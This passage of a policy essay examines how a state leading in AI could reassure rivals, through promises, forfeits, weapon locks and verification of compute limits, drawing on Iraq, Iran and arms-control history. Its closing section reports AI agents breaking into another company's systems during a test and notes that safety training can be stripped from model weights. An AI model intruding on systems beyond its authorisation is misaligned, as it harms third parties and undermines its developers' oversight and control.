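A state that ties its hands, by contrast, incurs a penalty only if it breaks its word. If the penalty is at least 30, even a hostile state has no reason to exploit its lead. Both types will make the promise, so the rival still cannot tell them apart, but it no longer needs to. If the penalty is only 20, a hostile state will make the promise, wait until it is dominant, break its word and still gain 10.

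The usual penalty for breaking a promise is a loss of reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that this would be large enough to make a US promise believable. Voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a dominant United States might not care how foreign governments responded. Some penalty would remain, since Americans might prefer a prosperous and admired country to one that ruled by force. Sunk costs could increase the penalty, because voters may be angrier about a broken promise they have already paid for.

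Reducible costs, which a state incurs now and recovers by keeping its word, must pass the same test, so in the example the state must stand to lose at least 30 if it breaks its word. Their advantage is that the loss is material and does not depend on anyone's disapproval.

A penalty can reveal that a state is hostile only in an unusual case. The hostile state must fear that its rival will catch up if it doesn't use its lead, consider that at least as bad as war, and face a penalty of 40 or more. It will then refuse to make the promise and accept war instead. Its rival learns that it is hostile, but the war still happens.

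In the model, a state's aims can also change. If the rival would lose 50 from exploitation and 10 from war, it will wait only if it sees no more than a 20% chance that a benign state will turn hostile and exploit its lead. Patell and Guest present this as a threat to tied hands too, but that seems too pessimistic. A penalty of 30 deters a state that was hostile from the start, so it would equally deter one that became hostile later. It fails only if the later government wants dominance more than the penalty's designers expected. Changing aims therefore weaken promises that rest on a government's character much more than they weaken promises backed by a large enough penalty.

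### Taking the option away

A foreclosure guarantee would make exploiting a lead very difficult or impossible, rather than only penalizing it. The United States might build AI systems that cannot do the most threatening things, such as design revolutionary weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. Or it might build systems that can do these things but refuse to, even when the government asks. A rival that was certain of such a guarantee would no longer have reason to fear American intentions.

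Neither version is available now. Dangerous capabilities may emerge as a by-product of general ones, so developers would have to find and remove them. Users regularly get AI systems to do things the developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can cheaply undo its training to refuse. Special hardware might enforce some limits on what AI systems can do, but its designers say it could take several years to develop. A rival would also have to check that the limits were real and that there was no secret system without them.

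Even a system that always refused to design weapons could help invent a sensor or material that human engineers then used in a weapon. Preventing this would mean blocking a lot of useful research. The system might also help build a successor without the restriction. Patell and Guest consider requiring each generation to pass the restriction on to the next, but this would be very hard to achieve and dangerous if it worked. Developers need to be able to correct an AI system's goals when they turn out to be wrong, and a method for making principles permanent would work just as well for bad principles.

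### Measures available now

Private diplomatic assurances prove little, since a hostile government could give them as easily as a benign one. Patell and Guest still think diplomacy would help. Officials who stress the same goals over many meetings provide some evidence of what they want. They can also draw attention to uses of AI that benefit both countries, such as eradicating diseases. Regular talks would show whether a rival believed the other American commitments, and would let a new administration renew them. A president could end the talks at any time, but the rival would notice and could take it as a warning.

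Appointing senior officials who have long defended state sovereignty has similar limits. Foreign governments may know little about the officials' records, and the officials will eventually leave. Those still in office may act differently once the country is far more powerful.

AI developers could write respect for sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how they intend their systems to behave. This would extend to AI a commitment the United States has already made in the United Nations Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. The change would cost little money, but a system trained on the principle might refuse military work that the government considered legitimate. A rival could read a published specification but could not tell from it how a secret military version of the system behaved.

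A developer could reverse the change by editing the specification and retraining the system. To make this harder, Patell and Guest suggest a public procedure for changing specifications, audits whenever the government removes the restriction from a system, and strict limits on who can use such a system. A determined government could still get around these rules, but more people would know what it was doing. Funding research to make systems follow their specifications would be weaker evidence that the promise is sincere, because developers want reliable systems anyway.

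The weapons that rivals would fear most would probably be secret. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive technology through Special Access Programs, and the secretary of defense can grant some of them "waived" status. This allows the secretary to leave information out of the usual reports and to tell only a few leading members and staff of the defence and intelligence committees in Congress. Patell and Guest propose three changes:

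- Bar waived status for weapons derived from AI.
- Declare that the United States would use such weapons only in response to aggression.
- Include the under secretary of defense for policy, who helps to oversee the programmes, in talks with rivals.

Wider reporting would increase the risk of leaks, and announcing the new rules might suggest that alarming weapons were on the way. A rival could see the rules but not the programmes, so it would have to trust members of Congress who are bound to keep the same secrets. The Pentagon could also reverse its own policy without asking anyone, whereas only Congress could reverse a ban written into law.

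Stronger congressional control over war would be easier for a rival to observe, because Congress passes laws in public. The Constitution requires Congress to approve a formal war, but presidents have often used force without asking Congress. The War Powers Resolution requires them to report within 48 hours and to end unauthorised hostilities within 60 days. Government lawyers argued in 2011 that American air strikes in Libya did not count as hostilities, and in 2018 that strikes in Syria did not amount to war in the constitutional sense. The Trump administration also said it did not need approval to bomb Iran's nuclear programme in 2025, though some members of Congress disagreed.

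A law that required the president to consult Congress before using force would give opponents of a surprise attack a chance to object. But its wording might exclude a first strike using AI, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. A bill introduced in 2014, for example, applied only to combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week.

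Covert action is another gap. The president normally has to notify the intelligence committees before a covert operation begins, but can restrict the notice to eight congressional leaders or delay it. Patell and Guest warn that these exceptions could leave Congress uninformed indefinitely. They suggest setting a fixed deadline for late notices and notifying more committees.

Such laws would make it harder for the president to act quickly and secretly in a real emergency, which helps to explain why Congress did not enact similar bills in 2014, 2021 or 2023. A later Congress could also repeal the laws or approve an attack, so they reassure only a rival that expects Congress to be more cautious than the president.

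### Deposits, locks and automatic penalties

None of these measures takes weapons away from the United States, so Patell and Guest also consider some that would limit the government's control over its own power. They call these further measures speculative. They think the United States is very unlikely to agree to them today, and are not sure that it should.

One way to make the promise believable is a forfeit. The United States would place something valuable with a third party and lose it if it exploited its lead. To deter a US government with hostile intentions, the forfeit must be worth more than that government expects to gain. Suppose the country's annual output is 100 and successful exploitation would bring in 10. If the chance of success is 40% and failure brings no loss besides the forfeit, the expected gain is 4, so a forfeit of 8 is more than enough.

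If the gain grows with the economy while the forfeit stays at 8, the expected gain will eventually exceed the forfeit. At 2% annual growth, it takes 35 years to catch up. If AI raises growth to 30% a year, it takes less than three. By the time output has grown tenfold, the expected gain is 40, five times the forfeit. Any chance of recovering the forfeit also makes it a weaker deterrent. If a hostile government had an even chance of seizing it back, the expected loss would be only 4, equal to the expected gain at the start.

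The holder could reduce this last risk by destroying the forfeit as soon as it saw an attack begin. The United States would then have to strike its rival and the holder at the same time to avoid losing the forfeit. Deciding when to return the forfeit is harder. If the United States gets it back on a fixed date, a hostile government can wait until then. A date long after the United States has developed powerful AI would at least give its rival time to negotiate or catch up.

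Patell and Guest suggest using collateral that the United States could leave abroad indefinitely and still use, so that no return date would be needed. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it had little control over and operate them remotely. If it exploited its lead, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could also add chips as its economy grew, so that the collateral kept its value.

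The United States would risk more than the data centres themselves. The host could cut off access during an unrelated dispute, or spy on the work. A rival could count the chips abroad with the host's help, but the count would not show how many the United States had at home. The United States could undo the arrangement by building enough computing power elsewhere to make the loss bearable. It might not need to, because the chips would matter less once AI had helped it develop the weapons it wanted.

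RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model to study agreements to hold back AI development. It finds that as AGI comes to seem close, less time remains to punish a state that cheats, so only penalties tied to what happens after AGI arrives may still deter cheating. The paper recommends developing these penalties before states need them, while ordinary punishment can still reinforce them. Anything a state would forfeit for breaking its promise would also have to matter to it after AGI arrives, so it could not be something that a state with AGI could easily replace.

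Another proposal is the active shield, a weapon built so that it can fire only in response to an attack. The engineer Eric Drexler discussed the idea in 1987, arguing that defence had always required weapons also useful for attack, but that new technology might allow weapons that checked the circumstances before firing. The closest existing device is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. But the lock restrains individuals, while an active shield would have to restrain the government that owned it.

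The United States would have to convert a large part of its arsenal, because a rival would still fear whatever weapons remained unrestricted. It could no longer attack with the converted weapons, and an enemy might use deception to keep them locked during a real attack. Rivals would have to inspect the weapons, check that nobody had tampered with them, and look for unrestricted replacements. A hostile American government could try to unlock the weapons by faking an attack on itself. Patell and Guest expect each side to argue for firing conditions that it secretly knows how to fake.

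A weapon that only has to determine its own location would be harder to fool. Patell and Guest imagine a Minuteman III, an American intercontinental nuclear missile, that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace. The United States could not use that missile to start a war or to retaliate, so this kind of lock suits only weapons that it does not need for deterrence. Purely defensive weapons can also be threatening, because a missile defence that never fires first could still protect the United States from retaliation after a US attack by other means.

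Automatic degradation would lock or destroy valuable American assets if there were evidence of an American first strike, for example by cutting power to military data centres. China may already have a crude version of this. Patell and Guest point to Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that American agencies say has kept access to critical infrastructure in the United States.

They also compare the idea to a rule in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party reported a serious breach, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in 2025, but Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back in force. Even a penalty that is supposed to be automatic depends on governments to carry it out. A physical switch would remove that dependence, but nobody could stop the penalty if it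 was triggered by mistake.

A false alarm could therefore be disastrous, and an enemy would have reason to cause one. A manual override would reduce that danger, but a hostile American government could use it to escape the penalty. Locking the assets for a limited time would make errors less harmful but would also weaken the penalty. The rival would have to be sure that the sensors and the switch worked, and the United States could still evade them by building new systems without them.

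### When partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest think a real rival would be far from certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. The rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to destroy other states. These proposals look weak if the rival is certain, but if it has such doubts, the United States has to reduce the rival's fear only enough to make waiting better than war.

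In the earlier example, where the rival would lose 50 from exploitation and 10 from war, it attacks only if it thinks the chance of exploitation is above 20%. Suppose it sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 60% chance that the United States would then obtain it, and an 80% chance that the United States would exploit that advantage. The overall chance of exploitation is 24%, so the rival attacks. If measures of restraint lower the last figure from 80% to 60%, the overall chance falls to 18% and the rival waits. If the rival were certain that the United States would obtain the advantage, those measures would have to lower the figure to 20%.

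The rival may also expect an American advantage to be temporary. In that case, the measures have to last only until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength. It then becomes more useful for the United States to hand over something of value as a pledge, to be returned on a set date.

However, uncertainty may disappear just when the United States needs it. If a breakthrough raised the first two figures to 90% each, the same measures would leave the overall chance at 49%, far above the limit. A poorly chosen measure could also make a rival more afraid. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might persuade it that the United States was close to building them, and so raise its fear of an American advantage more than they reduced its fear of American aims. Measures adopted before anyone has such weapons are less likely to have this effect.

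### Mutual restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes. The pledge would restrain the state that fears falling behind, whereas Patell and Guest want to restrain the state that is ahead. On its own, it would do little to remove the motive for preventive war, because a state that feared for its survival would break it. Mazarr accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to solve the problem. He wants the pledge to be a basis for further steps, including cooperation against biological terrorism and visible restraint in using new AI capabilities.

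Mazarr would also improve intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing so that the United States did not fall decisively behind. But his strategy, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", centers on resilience. The United States would hide, disperse and harden its AI facilities, protect its infrastructure against cyberattacks, prepare society to keep working through disruption, and preserve its ability to retaliate. He argues that nuclear peace during the Cold War rested on each side's ability to strike back after an attack, and that threats to sabotage AI projects reverse this logic by making first strikes routine.

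Mazarr can rely on fairly weak promises because he expects a gradual transition. He thinks superintelligence will emerge through a thousand small steps, at different times in different fields, and that many of its benefits will take years to reach factories and armies. If so, no state would gain complete dominance at a single moment. This matches Powell's finding that a large shift in power can happen peacefully in small steps. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change the situation, and his pledges would then be as hard to believe as any other promise a state can break with little consequence. Trying to keep pace is also risky, since each country may think the other is trying to get ahead.

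Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy puts still more weight on resilience and does not require China to believe an American promise. It also draws on the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and is meant to keep as many options open as possible for American leaders. In RAND's podcast interview *AGI Rideout* (2026), Mueller warns that leaders who see AI as a winner-takes-all race will neglect the race's stability. Frelinger adds that expectations about the future drive the competition, which leaves a lot of room for misunderstanding.

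Restraint makes exploitation seem less likely to a rival, while resilience reduces the harm the rival would suffer from it. If better defences halved the rival's loss from 50 to 25, it would attack only if it saw more than a 40% chance of exploitation. At the original estimate of 24%, it would wait even without a promise.

But those defences would have to be the rival's own. Rideout would make American leaders less afraid of Chinese AI, and so less likely to strike first, but it would not protect China from an American lead. Chinese leaders might even find it threatening, because attacking China would be safer for the United States if American forces could defeat China's AI-enabled weapons. The United States could offset this by not trying to stop China from strengthening its nuclear deterrent and cyber defences. It would have to accept a less vulnerable rival, but China would not have to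 trust a later American president to keep a promise, because cancelling a promise would be easier than defeating those defences.

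## Can a state prove that it is limiting a capability?

A rising state can also try to reassure a declining one by limiting how much power it builds, instead of promising not to use that power. Patell and Guest treat this as a separate strategy. Their examples are deliberately keeping AI capabilities in balance between countries and not developing superintelligence. Slower growth can remove the incentive for preventive war, but only if the declining state can verify that the rising state is keeping to the limit.

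States seldom agree to such limits, even though an arms race, like a war, is wasteful: the two sides could agree on the outcome it would produce and save the money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse because inspectors who can find hidden weapons can also learn things that would help an attacker. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors in.

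### Too little inspection and too much

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state may secretly arm and the other may monitor it. The monitoring state can offer a settlement or take action such as going to war or building up its own arms. The other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in weapons. Inspection must be thorough enough to deter cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack than keep the agreement, which they call the security requirement.

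A simplified example with invented figures shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose the inspected state would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 6 if caught. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *d*, the state will comply when its expected loss from cheating, 6*d*, is at least its expected gain, 4(1 − *d*), so *d* must be at least 40%.

Suppose also that the agreement is worth 2 to the monitoring state. Without inspections, an attack would be worth −2, but the inspectors' findings add 8*d* to the value of attacking. The monitoring state will prefer to attack if −2 + 8*d* exceeds 2, which means *d* is above 50%. Any detection rate between 40% and 50% therefore keeps both sides to the agreement.

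If the inspected sites hold more secrets, so that inspections add 12*d* to the value of an attack, the upper limit falls to 33% and no level of inspection works. A greater temptation to cheat has the same effect. If undetected cheating would gain the inspected state 9, inspectors would have to catch it at least 60% of the time. Coe and Vaynman therefore expect a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons to need less monitoring than a complete ban, since a few hidden weapons would change the balance of power less. They show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both states can arm.

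The model adds a second commitment problem to the one that causes preventive war. The rising state has to convince its rival that it will keep to the limit, and the rival has to convince the rising state that it will not exploit what its inspectors see.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 avoided this problem because states could monitor battleships without inspections. The ships were huge, took years to build and usually stood in open shipyards, where spies could see them. Aircraft and armies were harder to monitor, because a factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers. France wanted inspections of these forces, but Britain refused. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far Britain's stocks of war material had fallen, which the First Lord called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

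The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way to reduce the conflict between transparency and security. In the early 1980s they discussed eliminating intermediate-range missiles, which moved on launchers and could escape satellites. The United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept such inspections themselves, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar.

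In the second round of talks, the United States proposed intrusive inspections at a single production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were resisting inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military power. The two governments signed a treaty in 1987. The Americans knew that the Soviet Union could still hide some violations, but verification only had to make cheating unattractive.

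Political change may also make states more willing to accept inspections. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from leadership change or social unrest can make arms control possible. States that had relied on informal understandings may then want a lightly monitored agreement as a hedge, while those that had expected deception may take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification. Copeland sees the possibility of new leaders as a reason to discount a rival's present goodwill, but on Vaynman's account it can be a reason to seek a limit that does not depend on goodwill.

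### When civilian and military uses look alike

Whether inspectors can verify a limit also depends on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines 24 military technologies, nearly all of which also have civilian uses. It compares how easily an observer can distinguish the military uses from the civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use each technology. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more about things other than the limited capability when the technology is widely used.

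| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles: few obstacles to verification | Warships and aircraft: states rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them | Cyber weapons and recent drones: a "dead zone" in which agreements almost always fail |

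A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to inspect the inside. States allow this partly because a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks, aircraft or war plans. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but did not mention any risk to West Germany's conventional forces. They also thought inspections would reduce Moscow's incentive to attack by showing that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

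Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone decides whether states reach an agreement. In some of their cases, such as hypersonic weapons, states had other reasons not to want an agreement. But the nuclear cases are useful for judging reassurance, because inspections could make the inspected state safer. Iraq and Iran both accepted nuclear inspections, and other states attacked both of them.

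### Iraq

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2014) explains how a state can be attacked over weapons it is not building. A rival can deter a weapons programme it can see, but a state may be tempted to finish a hidden one and reveal the weapons only once it has them. Because the rival knows this, it may attack without conclusive evidence that a programme exists.

A rival might attack on little evidence. Suppose it would lose 10 if the state acquired a new weapon and 2 by fighting a war that was certain to prevent it. It would attack if it thought the chance of a hidden programme was above 20%. If it would lose only 1 by fighting, it would attack at anything above 10%, even though most states suspected at just above that level would be innocent. A state that is easy to defeat therefore has to provide more convincing proof.

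The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to end its pursuit of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Investigators later found that Iraq had no such weapons and had suspended its programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them after sanctions ended. It had hidden much of its earlier work, some of which came to light only when President Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. According to Coe and Vaynman, American intelligence agencies therefore relied almost entirely on presumption when they later concluded that the programmes continued. The agencies did not expect to find direct evidence because Iraq was good at concealment.

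Debs and Monteiro believe that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had stopped its weapons programs. Coe and Vaynman argue that inspectors could have watched every possible site continuously, at a small cost compared with the war. They note that American-led investigators established the facts after the invasion. But those investigators worked in an occupied country whose government had fallen, so their success shows that the evidence existed, not that Saddam could have survived letting foreigners collect it.

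Saddam had good reason to fear inspections even though he had no weapons to hide. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and American intelligence officers had penetrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The security office that had hidden the weapons programmes also protected him. Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly at sites like these, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence of weapons.

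In a blog post about their theory, Debs and Monteiro reject the common view that misperception or irrationality caused the Iraq War. Iraq's obstruction of inspections makes their argument hard to fully accept. A rational government can attack by mistake when it is uncertain, but American officials also misread the evidence they had because they did not see how dangerous inspections were for Saddam.

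Preventive wars can have causes other than uncertainty about a state's capabilities. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, and in March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. If it wanted to remove Saddam whatever the inspectors found, better verification would not have prevented the invasion.

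### Iran

Under a 2015 agreement with the United States and other powers, Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. It could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, far below the roughly 90% needed for a bomb. Inspectors closely monitored its reactors and enrichment plants but did not routinely visit military bases, where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a weapon. Critics saw this as a serious gap. Coe and Vaynman reply that easy access to the bases would also have given the United States targets for a future war, so Iran might have rejected an agreement that closed the gap.

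President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. He restored the sanctions, and Iran lost much of what it had received in return for its restraint. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019 and enriching uranium to 60% in 2021.

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel then attacked Iran, and the United States joined in bombing its nuclear sites. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the attacks prevented the visit and that the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is.

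American and Israeli strikes on 28 February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and started another war, in which the attackers again hit nuclear sites. Inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but have not been able to enter the bombed sites since June 2025. Also in September, the IAEA's board referred Iran to the United Nations Security Council for breaking its nuclear obligations, the first referral in 20 years (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the council in late October that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

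A confidential IAEA report in November proposed "incremental steps" towards inspections. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said on 15 November that Iran would not allow inspectors into the damaged sites until its conditions were met and the war had definitively ended. He also suspected that the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). An inspector who could find the missing uranium could also see which tunnels had survived, although Gharibabadi's suspicion may be an excuse. Four days later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

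The attacks left outsiders knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme. Just beforehand, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. It no longer knows where this uranium is. Grossi said in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged sites. Observers can often notice construction from a distance, but not a few hundred kilograms of material that someone has moved. In Debs and Monteiro's theory, the agency's ignorance can be enough to cause another attack, even though it is not evidence that Iran is making a bomb.

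The state that demands a limit also has to keep its side of the bargain. Iran obeyed the limits but lost the sanctions relief when the American government changed. Copeland's worry about future leaders therefore applies to the declining state as well as the rising one. A rising state has little reason to slow down if it expects its rival to take the concession and then abandon the agreement. Third parties also matter, because a state that never signed the agreement, as Israel did not, is free to decide that the agreement does not provide enough safety.

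But by the time Israel and the United States attacked in 2025, Iran had been exceeding its limits for six years, and its uranium was much closer to weapons grade. Supporters of the agreement can argue that the attacks resulted from its collapse, while opponents can argue that Iran would have sought a weapon anyway. It is unclear from the record which side is right.

### How great powers differ

Iraq and Iran were much weaker than the states that attacked them, and neither had nuclear weapons. The United States could expect to win quickly and suffer little damage at home, so it could act on a suspicion. In the earlier example, if the attacker would lose 50 from a war instead of 2, it would not attack to avoid a loss of 10, even if it was certain that the other state was cheating. Nuclear powers can therefore accept less reliable verification from each other than the United States wanted from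 Iraq. But if a hidden AI programme threatened a loss of 100, a 50% chance that the programme existed would be enough to justify an attack.

A great power has less reason than Iraq had to fear that inspections will lead to an invasion, but it has more secrets to protect, which may include the plans on which its nuclear deterrent depends. It can refuse access to its factories and bases more easily than Iraq could, but it can also demand the same access to its rival. The United States and the Soviet Union could each punish a breach by building more weapons, whereas Iran had no comparable way to punish the United States for withdrawing from the nuclear deal.

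Coe and Vaynman expect verification to be easier in open societies, because journalists and companies already reveal much of what inspectors would look for. China would therefore have an advantage in monitoring American AI, and the United States would need more cooperation from China than China needed from it. The United States was in the same position with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. China could regard applying the same inspection rules to both countries as unequal in practice.

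### What a limit on AI would have to show

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone because the same system may plan deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army, and because many weapons and industries will use AI. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, they reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". A nuclear inspector learns little about a state's conventional forces, but an inspector of an advanced AI model would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and the plans for using it.

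One proposal is for "AI cartels", in which leading states and companies would agree to give military AI distinct hardware or safety procedures so that rivals could recognise it. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to markets. This could make later limits easier to verify, but it would not slow anyone's growth. A state that hoped to gain a decisive advantage would have the strongest reason to leave out these distinguishing features.

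Vaynman and Volpe also suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess. They acknowledge that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for many uses of AI, but a state that fears a disarming strike can't wait until it is attacked to learn that the rules were broken.

Coe and Vaynman's argument is strongest against limits on military AI. A limit on all large-scale AI development would not require inspectors to tell military projects from civilian ones. They mention a similar possibility from the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers could have made land forces easier to limit by banning all motor vehicles, including civilian ones, but their economies would have suffered. A general limit on AI would likewise deprive its members of some medical and commercial uses.

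Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states may be unable to accept an agreement on AI unless they can verify it. Computing power is probably the most practical thing to limit, because training an advanced model takes many specialised chips. Each government would have to show that its declared computing stayed within the limit and that it had no large amount of undeclared computing.

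Suppose an agreement banned AI training runs of more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a run that size would take about 29,000 chips 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would draw about 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide completely. But a state with only 10,000 undeclared chips could still complete the run in about 290 days.

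### Counting chips and data centres

Satellites can already find large data centres from their buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. According to Coe and Vaynman, similar satellite monitoring made the first agreement on strategic arms possible after an earlier proposal had failed in 1964. But satellites cannot show what the chips inside are computing, and a state could divide its work among several ordinary-looking sites.

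A register of chips would help with this. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so manufacturers could record each one and its buyer, and inspectors could visit a random sample. Inspectors could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a coded message from a trusted computer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from that computer. This can reveal that a chip has moved to another continent, but not across a city.

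The register would not include chips that a state bought before the agreement, smuggled in or made in a secret factory. As China makes more of its own chips, records from foreign manufacturers would also cover less of its supply. Small errors matter because the totals are large. If a country had 2 million chips, inspectors who accounted for 99% of them would still miss 20,000.

### Checking the work inside

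Inspectors at a declared data centre could count the chips and compare the chips' work with the owner's records. To check the records without reading everything, they could ask the developer to save its progress at regular intervals and then rerun a random sample of segments. If 5% of the segments were false, a sample of 60 would include at least one false segment about 95% of the time. The sample would not reveal computing that the developer had left out of the records, so inspectors would also have to monitor the chips' power use or connections.

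Reruns could expose the developer's algorithms and data. The two states could instead use a sealed computer that both had examined and that reported only whether the results matched. This would serve the same purpose as the sensor that American officials designed for Soviet missiles. Each side would still have to be sure that the other had not altered the computer.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify rules on large-scale AI. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state that defeated one could still be caught by another. Baker and colleagues are hopeful that states could eventually verify compliance this way, but warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built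 or seriously tested.

Whistleblowers are especially useful for finding hidden projects, because large projects need many skilled people. But they can only report what they know, and speaking out is much more dangerous in some countries than in others. A government that punishes disclosure severely may appear to comply only because people are afraid to report violations.

### Chips that enforce the rules

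*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second processor to each AI chip, which would monitor how the chip was used and could block work that broke agreed rules, such as a limit on training. A secure enclosure would protect the processor from tampering. Both states could examine its design and update the rules by agreement. The processor could confirm that a rule had been followed without revealing the work, which would ease the conflict between transparency and security.

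Once the hardware existed, a state would still have to fit it to its existing chips or retire them. The state would also have years of unsupervised access to the chips on its territory, and could assign its best engineers to break into a few of them. If they found a flaw in the shared design, the state might be able to defeat the hardware on all of its chips at once.

Like inspectors in Iraq, the hardware could also endanger the state that accepts it by helping an attacker. If a rival secretly learned how to change the hardware's rules, it could shut down the other state's AI during a crisis. Each government would want strong protection against such interference, but also confidence that the other could not switch off the controls on its own AI.

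| Method | What it could show | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use now | Cannot show what the chips compute |
| Chip register and location checks | Where registered chips are | Possible with existing technology, but needs manufacturers' cooperation | Old, smuggled or secretly made chips |
| On-site counts and sample reruns | Whether declared work matches the records | Counting is possible now; secure reruns between rivals need development and testing | Undeclared sites |
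| Rule-enforcing hardware | That each equipped chip obeys the limits | Perhaps several years away | Tampering, and chips without the hardware |

Satellite monitoring and inspections could begin before the hardware was ready. They would provide weaker evidence than the hardware, but the 1987 missile agreement suggests that a limit can be useful without perfect verification. Whether the weaker evidence is enough depends on how much a state could gain from the computing power it managed to hide, and that gain is likely to change quickly.

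### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable systems with less computing. If they halve the requirement every year, the banned system, which now needs 29,000 chips for 100 days, could be trained in the same 100 days with about 14,500 chips next year, 3,600 after three years and 900 after five. The 20,000 chips missing from the earlier register would need about 145 days to train it today, 73 days a year from now and 18 days after three years.

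The two states could lower the limit each year to compensate for better algorithms. Inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller data centres, including many that had nothing to do with advanced AI, and the risk to other secrets would grow. The states would also have to agree on how fast algorithms were improving. To calculate this accurately, each would have to reveal discoveries that its rival didn't know about.

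An algorithm is much harder to monitor than a chip because it can fit in a short document or a researcher's memory, where satellites cannot photograph it. Developers may also make an existing model more capable by giving it better tools or more time to work on each problem. A government could therefore obey every limit on computing and still make a sudden advance, which its rival might discover too late to adjust peacefully.

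Limits on chips would still have some value. More efficient algorithms let each chip do more, but a state with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a system at once. The limits would also slow experiments, since researchers need computing power to find out which ideas work. They are best understood as a way to delay progress, and a declining state would have to decide how much reassurance to draw from a delay of unknown length.

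### When developers lose control

So far, the danger has come from a government that decides to cheat. AI systems may also do things that neither their government nor their developer intended. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to an August report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

A government that relied on a developer's assurances could honestly make a false declaration. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese network, Chinese leaders would have to decide whether the United States had ordered the attack, had been careless, or could not have prevented it. They could not determine this from an inspection showing that the developer had stayed within its computing limit.

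A government can vouch more confidently for the number of chips in its data centres than for how the AI systems running on them will behave. Even an accurate chip count might understate the computing power available to those systems, because AI agents that can break into other companies' computers may also gain the use of machines that their government never declared.

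## What have the United States and China signalled about AI so far?

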